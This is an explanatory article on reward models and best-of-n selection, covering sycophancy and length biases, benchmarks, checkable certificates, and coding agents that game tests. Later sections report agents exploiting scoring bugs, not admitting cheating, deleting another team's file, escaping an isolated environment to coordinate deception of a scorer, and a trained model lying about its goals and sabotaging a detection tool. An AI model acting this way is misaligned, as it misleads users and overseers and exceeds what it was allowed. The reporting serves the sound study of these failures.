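For large n, the covariance is positive if agreeing answers are more common among the highest-scoring candidates than among all candidates. Suppose 30% of all candidates agree with the mistake, but 60% of the top tenth by score do. If agreement is evenly spread within the top tenth and within the rest, the highest-scoring candidate agrees 48% of the time with ten candidates and 60% of the time with 50. This can happen even if agreeing answers have a lower average score than the others.

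In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, users suggested wrong answers to factual questions or challenged correct ones. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then ran ordinary best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority.

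Shapira and colleagues trace the bias towards agreement to labellers' comparisons, but counting which answer wins each comparison isn't enough to predict it. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but 99% prefer a tenth correction to it. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten comparisons by majority vote. In Bradley–Terry scores, however, it leads those nine corrections by only 0.4 each and trails the tenth by 4.6, so the corrections have a slightly higher average score. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts, because labellers then reward agreement with their own misconceptions.

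### Removing one bias at a time

A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for padded and concise answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the "length direction". Before computing a new answer's score, they removed the component of its list along that direction. For example, if the length direction is (1, 0), an answer represented by (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

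On arithmetic problems with 64 candidates each, this correction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length was evidently not the main reason these reward models chose wrong answers. A similar correction made the models less averse to hedging. It failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses.

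Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect selection or training towards others. It cites a study in which a generator trained to exploit only length or only sycophancy came to exploit the other as well. It also points out that part of the link between length and score is legitimate, because extra words sometimes add information. A correction that removes the whole link would therefore penalise useful detail.

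Some of reward models' preferences have no obvious connection with quality. Fein and colleagues measured how closely each answer matched the typical style of each of ten language models, and found that every reward model systematically favoured or penalised some of those styles. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles. Language models acting as judges can also be made to give high scores to answers with no content.

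### How researchers benchmark reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a test in which a reward model scores a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and passes if the better one scores higher. Guessing would pass 50% of the time. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in training.

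*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. Five parts of the test cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The sixth uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

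Choosing the best of four answers is a stricter test than comparing pairs because a single error is enough to fail, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes about its own version of the measure. If a reward model ranks the correct answer above each of the three wrong ones 90% of the time, and these errors are independent, it ranks the correct answer first only 73% of the time.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts results in use by having 113 reward models choose among 16 candidates on seven sets of tasks. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the outputs they chose. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from poor ones, but weaker evidence about advice and essays, because six of the seven sets have known answers or programs that check the output. The models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation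 easier to obtain than among the few models a developer would seriously consider.

The benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of training. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar results, as long as they were built from the same base model as the generator. When the base models differed, training with even a high-scoring reward model often brought no improvement.

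Benchmarks also predict best-of-n results less well when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models match individual users' preferences. The rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.09 for two and 0.26 for the third. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so they may be very imprecise.

Benchmarks also have unchecked parts. RewardBench 2 counted an answer to a factual question as accurate if two language models independently judged it accurate, and the researchers did only spot checks. A reward model that shared those judges' misconceptions would lose no points for them.

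### Errors that average accuracy misses

Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 table with an average of 84.1%, but it favoured the user's wrong answer 31% of the time in Fein and colleagues' test, so a high average doesn't rule out a serious weakness on one kind of request.

The wrong answers in a benchmark are also fixed in advance, while the wrong answers that best-of-n selects are ones that the particular reward model overrates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. A wrong answer can be selected even if wrong answers score lower on average, provided their scores vary more.

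Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and the reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The model ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 67% of the time, so picking the higher-scoring of two candidates raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. But a wrong answer is 17 times as likely as a correct one to score above 4, so with 100 candidates, the highest-scoring one is correct only about 11% of the time.

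Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of top-scoring Python programs with overall accuracy. When the reward model Eurus scored programs by one Llama model, the top eighth were 13.0 percentage points more accurate than average. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth were 12.7 points less accurate than average, and choosing from 32 candidates gave accuracy 17.8 points below its peak. A single accuracy figure for Eurus would combine these opposite results. The wrong programs with top scores were polished, so a filter for obvious defects would probably not have removed them.

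*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations predict performance in use better than average scores do. Reporting a model's worst results alongside its average may therefore help.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The case for learned judgement despite these errors goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). They assume that a model can learn from feedback what users want, even when nobody can define it precisely. They also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train systems to do things they couldn't do themselves, and use those systems to help evaluate still harder work.

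Leike and colleagues note that evaluating an outcome may be as hard as producing it if the outcome is only a "yes" or "no". They expect evaluation to be the easier task if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

Several results support the claim that reward models tend to favour correct answers. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers improved the choice of arithmetic solutions even when the verifiers were much smaller than the generator. The best reward models on RewardBench 2 pick the correct answer from four more than 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Shapira and colleagues found that the scores favoured correcting a user's mistake on most of the prompts where the user suggested one.

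The objection is that evaluators can't penalise errors they don't see, and that optimisation favours these errors. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues (2024). They trained language models on human approval and then had people judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer, and more time or better tools might have exposed some of the errors.

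Shapira and colleagues later identified a possible mechanism for part of this. They prove that training raises sycophancy when the reward favours agreement, and a model they examined was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. The mechanism depends on a preference already present in the labels and doesn't require a generator that sets out to mislead.

A model that can produce correct work may still judge it poorly. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests models on 250 pairs of formal proofs, with errors introduced in five ways. Models specialised in writing such proofs scored poorly as judges on all five kinds of error. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged proofs one at a time, its accuracy ranged from 52% to 78%. These results show a gap in particular models, but don't establish that judging proofs is inherently harder than writing them. Specialised training may have left the proof writers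 bad at giving verdicts.

Asking for an explanation makes evaluation easier only if the evaluator can tell whether the explanation is true. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a model trained as a judge, had an accuracy of 94% on one kind of error but only 20% on proofs with misleading explanations in ordinary language.

The evidence on both sides fits the narrower claim that judging is easier than producing when a mistake is visible or when someone can point it out briefly. For example, one failing input can expose a bug in a program, but no short piece of evidence can show that the program has no bugs.

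### Rubrics, separate claims and legible answers

A rubric divides a judgement into criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and politeness. A judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores. This shows what the overall score is based on, although each criterion still needs a judgement.

A rubric-based reward model fitted to preferences can still reward undesirable behaviour. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted one to preferences from Gemma, a language model that had been told to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, so more sycophantic answers scored higher. Because the weights were readable, the researchers could find this error and require undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or less. The paper notes that a reward model is less able to learn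 a bias that depends on information missing from the rubric. But an important quality missing from the rubric also receives no credit.

Other failures come from how a judge applies a rubric. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the mistakes of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2 and includes a separate category for mistakes the rubric didn't cause. A good criterion such as "contains no factual errors" helps little if the judge can't recognise the errors.

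Splitting an answer into single claims makes some errors easier to find. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) divides a text, such as a biography, into short factual statements and measures the share that a reference source supports. This replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones, some of which only require looking something up.

Which answer wins then depends partly on how the system combines the results for each claim. Suppose the check on each claim is right 95% of the time. An answer with ten true claims passes all ten checks only 60% of the time, so requiring a perfect record penalises detailed answers. Ranking by the share of supported claims can favour answers that state the obvious. An answer with ten obvious truths scores 100% and beats one with nineteen useful truths and one mistake, which scores 95%. Neither rule checks whether the claims answer the question, whether the answer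 omits something important, or whether the conclusion follows from the claims.

A third approach trains the generator to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic problems in two roles. The helpful role wrote correct solutions that a smaller verifier would accept, and the deceptive role wrote wrong solutions that would fool it. The researchers also retrained the verifier to tell the two apart. Over the course of training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the deceptive ones. The training depended on known correct answers, which are unavailable for most advice or research plans.

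### Certificates and unchecked claims

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a case where a program can check one verdict but not the other. A language model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this certificate. If it answers "correct", it receives its reward without any check. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff when the function has a bug. (Their tests could have exposed the bugs, but they withheld the tests from the reward to imitate bugs that tests miss.)

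Let b be the reward for an unchecked "correct", r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. On a buggy function, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training reinforces answers that earn more than the average of several answers to the same prompt, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives if

pr/b > 1.

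One of their models started with p = 0.735. If a valid counterexample and a bluff both earn a reward of 1, an attempt earns 0.735 on average, so training should teach the model to bluff. For attempts to earn more than bluffs on average, the reward for a valid counterexample has to exceed 1.36.

They tested the prediction on two code models, logic puzzles and school arithmetic, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". Most runs with a ratio well below 1 ended with the model almost always giving the unchecked answer, and no run above 1 did. On code, the evidence near the threshold is weak. Both models collapsed into bluffing at 0.95 and stayed honest at 2, but at 1.25 their honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training stopped.

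Slightly below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the model learns to write better certificates before it stops attempting them. On the easier logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty dropped to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. In comparison runs, the honest verdict earned a random reward with the same initial average. All nine comparison runs that started below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five survived and two were undecided. The check therefore gave the model an incentive to improve its certificates, in addition to setting an average reward.

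Raising the reward for certificates also has a limit. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Updates that encouraged the answer "buggy" on faulty functions had also made the models more likely to give it on correct ones. Training with a generous reward and then reducing it worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, the model trained this way was 78% to 82% honest at the end, compared with 20% to 47% when it trained with the lower reward throughout.

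A model that bluffed had not necessarily lost the ability to distinguish the cases. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on the easier puzzles. In the ten models that collapsed, the classifier still gave the higher score to the right member of a random pair of puzzles 92% to 99% of the time. Their experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters and no more than 200 training steps, often with one run per setting, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger systems or open-ended tasks.

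The same rewards work differently in best-of-n. If r is larger than b, a valid counterexample always beats a bluff in the same pool, however low p is. Suppose 30% of candidates attempt a counterexample and 70% of these attempts succeed. Each candidate then has a 21% chance of exposing the bug, and the chance that none of ten does is about 9%. Selection doesn't change the generator, so it can't make the generator attempt counterexamples less often.

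However, when the verdict in every candidate is "correct", the pool contains no certificate. This happens both when the function is sound and when it has a bug that no candidate identifies. Each failed attempt to find a counterexample makes a bug less likely, as each passed test does, but how much less likely depends on how good the generator is at finding that kind of bug, which the checker does not measure.

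## Reports on coding agents and selection in use

In 2025, Anthropic described combining tests with a learned scoring model to choose among a coding agent's attempts at the same problem. Its accounts are short and come from product announcements, but they describe selection by the company that builds and sells Claude, the model that generated the attempts.

### How Anthropic chose among attempts

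The earliest of these accounts, Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), reports results on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% using computation equivalent to 256 independent samples per question and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Extra samples kept improving results with the scoring model after majority voting stopped improving. The version Anthropic released to users didn't include this kind of selection.

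For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described a procedure for the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified:

1. Make several attempts at the problem in parallel.
2. Discard patches that break the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing functions still work.
3. Use an internal scoring model to choose among the remaining patches.

The hidden tests that determine the benchmark score are not used to choose among patches. A patch that changes nothing would pass the visible regression tests, so they can't show that a patch fixes the reported bug. Selection relies on the scoring model for that.

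Anthropic later reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over ten trials without selection. R&D World, a trade publication, describes the same procedure for this model and reports 82% with selection.

Builder Daily's *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (April 2026), a summary of a paper by Kim, Yang and Niu, describes a more elaborate method that turns each attempt into a structured record of its hypotheses, progress and failures. The method then combines the attempts through a tournament vote and a separate step that distils and refines them, so the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't come from selection alone.

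| Model | Without selection | With selection | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with refinement) | 70.9% | 77.6% | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the method's gain as a share of the problems previously failed. The figures are plausible given the independent experiments, in which Shum and colleagues' learned verifier removed 23% of their stronger agent's failures with 32 attempts.

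Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts for its coding results, or the share of problems for which at least one attempt succeeded. The selector was nearly perfect if that share was 82% for Opus 4, but it missed most of the available gain if the share was 95%. The results also don't separate the effect of discarding patches from the effect of the scoring model.

Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* objects that the higher scores came from a version users could not access. Customers who make one attempt should expect results closer to the first column, while those who make several also need a scoring model to choose among them, since Anthropic's was internal.

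### When the generator has learned to pass

The patches in the early program repair studies came from fixed templates, so a wrong patch passed the tests only by accident. Developers now often train coding models with reinforcement learning that rewards passing automatic checks. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that a model may learn to exploit these checks unless developers design the training tasks carefully.

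Suppose a generator can't solve a task legitimately but games the tests in 2% of its attempts, and the checker accepts only those attempts. With n candidates, the chance that the checker picks a gamed one is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Candidates | 2% of attempts gamed | 0.7% of attempts gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

The first column of results matches the earlier example of accidental errors that occur once in fifty candidates. But here the pool contains no right answer, so the best outcome would be for every candidate to fail, because the user would then know that the task remained unsolved. Gaming removes this warning more often as the pool grows.

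The second column shows the effect of a model that games its tasks 65% less often. That is the reduction Anthropic claims for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, relative to Sonnet 3.7, on tasks especially prone to shortcuts and loopholes. The claim is relative, and the table's 2% starting rate is only an assumption. At that rate, the 65% reduction for single attempts shrinks to about 42% with 100 candidates and to almost nothing with 1,000.

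Gaming does less damage on tasks the generator can solve without gaming, because some of the passing patches are then real solutions. A scoring model could raise or lower the chance of picking a gamed patch, depending on whether it ranks gamed patches above real solutions.

### How often agents game their tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited faults in scoring code instead of solving the task. When the models were asked about such strategies, their answers rejected them and correctly identified them as contrary to users' wishes. A more detailed specification might therefore not have helped, unlike in the list example, where the request did not distinguish the largest element from the first.

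A year later, gaming was so common in one evaluation that the result was almost unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it exploited bugs in the evaluation environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

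| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same model therefore appears able to do either a day and a half of skilled work or nearly seven weeks of it. A selection system whose checker was fooled would record the larger figure. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far beyond the best systems of the time.

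Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. Every attempt METR ran on those tasks must have involved detected cheating, so no selector could have found an honest solution among them. Users also have the most reason to make several attempts when tasks are long.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

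*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that each offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The benchmark links some tasks in chains to imitate the longer work that agents do in practice.

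The security company Gray Swan published the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's test for reward hacking, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives the same highest and lowest rates.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
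|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test is small. If each of the 25 scenarios ran five times, a rate of 0.8% would be about one run in 125. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance may explain the order of models with similar rates, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that.

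Gray Swan's definition is broader than METR's and includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using. The two organisations' rates therefore can't be compared directly. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

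Scenarios like these contain a tempting shortcut by design. That makes them useful for comparing models, but the rates probably overstate how often the same models game ordinary tasks, where there may be no shortcut.

### From one attempt to many

The rate of gaming in single attempts isn't enough to predict the result of selection. Suppose two models each game 4% of their attempts across 25 scenarios, and so would have the same rate in a table like Gray Swan's. The first games 4% of attempts at every scenario, so 100 attempts at a given scenario have a 98% chance of including a gamed one. The second always games one scenario and never the other 24, so a gamed attempt is available in only 4% of scenarios, whether the system makes one attempt or 100.

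Real models probably fall between these extremes, just as the chance of an honest solution varies widely between problems. Publishing the rate for each scenario as well as the average would help narrow the range, but small samples would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is the same in every scenario, the chance of at least one gamed attempt among ten is 11% at one end of its interval and 56% at the other.

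These calculations also assume that attempts are independent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The incident shows how parallel attempts can stop being independent, although it did not involve best-of-n selection. If one agent finds a way to fool the checker and shares it, most of the pool may use it. Any selector that relies on voting would then favour the exploit.

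None of these reports measures how much best-of-n raises the rate of gamed outputs from a deployed model. The evaluations record what agents do in individual attempts, and the developers' accounts record how many selected patches pass the benchmark's tests. The 87% in the example above was therefore calculated from assumed rates, not observed. To measure the effect, researchers could sample many attempts at each task, identify the gamed ones by careful review, and compare their share of all attempts with their share of those the selector picks from pools of different sizes.

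### What models learn from gameable tasks

Anthropic ran two experiments on what else a model learns when its training rewards gaming. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately created or collected conditions that encouraged gaming, so the models differ from the ones Anthropic releases.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment from November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to game the tasks and also developed behaviour that nobody had trained, including deception about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misaligned behaviour.

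After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a test using only conversations would have missed the problem.

The researchers also varied the instructions the model received during training. Strict warnings against gaming led to much more of the other misbehaviour, while instructions that allowed gaming greatly reduced it. Their explanation is that a model trained with permission doesn't come to associate gaming with deception and sabotage. Anthropic says it uses this technique when training Claude, as a precaution against undetected gaming. The technique limits what the model learns from gaming, but doesn't by itself stop it from gaming.

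The second experiment, from August 2026, found a narrower effect. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", gamed many tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would receive a grade and made a grader clearly visible.

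Faisal summarises Anthropic's August research more pessimistically, as evidence that models which learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. The two accounts may emphasise different parts of the same result, since a visible grader did lead the model to do things it otherwise refused.

The experiments differ mainly in how far the damage spread. In the 2025 experiment it extended to deception and sabotage, while in the 2026 experiment it stayed within tasks that looked graded. The starting points may explain some of this, since the first experiment began with a pretrained model and the second with a version of Claude. The results are also closer than they first appear, because after further training the 2025 model behaved differently in conversation than in programming.

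Astral Codex Ten also reports the experience of Nostalgebraist, a writer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable in everyday work. He has noticed overconfidence and invented facts, but none of the elaborate gaming reported on benchmarks. This is one person's impression, and he would not have noticed a successful deception, but it is consistent with the 2026 result.

The narrower finding is only partly reassuring for a selection system, because a pipeline that runs tests on every attempt resembles a graded task, especially if the agent can see the tests or its instructions mention them. Gaming may therefore be more common in such a pipeline than in ordinary conversation with the same model, though neither experiment tested this.

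### Filtering out gamed attempts

A selector can try to remove gamed candidates before ranking the rest. Asking the agent whether it cheated is unlikely to be enough, given the UK results. The agent's summary is also poor evidence, as Jain and colleagues found when their learned verifier relied on an agent's remark that its fix worked.

The agent's written reasoning may be more useful. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. A filter that caught all of these and nothing else would lower the rate of gamed attempts in the earlier example from 2% to 0.56%. With 100 candidates, at least one gamed candidate would still pass the filter 43% of the time.

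Training the generator on the attempts that pass such a filter is riskier than using the filter only for selection, because training could favour attempts that game the task without mentioning it. METR similarly argues that training against the model's reasoning would pressure the model to conceal its intentions, so it approves of OpenAI's decision not to do this.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting gamed programs and checked them against human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while additional tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. This may be because a program with an ordinary bug can also fail a hidden test, so failure doesn't prove gaming. The ambiguity matters less for selection, because the system should reject both buggy and gamed programs.

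Some checks need no new answers from the user. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes tasks in which a model is given a few labelled examples and must write a rule that explains them. The intended rule might be that plants with purple leaves are toxic. A model can instead list the answers, such as that plant 1 is toxic and plant 2 is safe, and a simple correctness check accepts the list. The researchers detect this by renaming the plants and running the check again. The intended rule still passes, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

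Checking a rule on renamed examples suits sparse specifications well because the labels are already known, but it catches only rules that depend on the names. If every toxic plant in the examples has both purple leaves and thorns, a rule about thorns passes before and after the renaming, even if the user meant the leaves.
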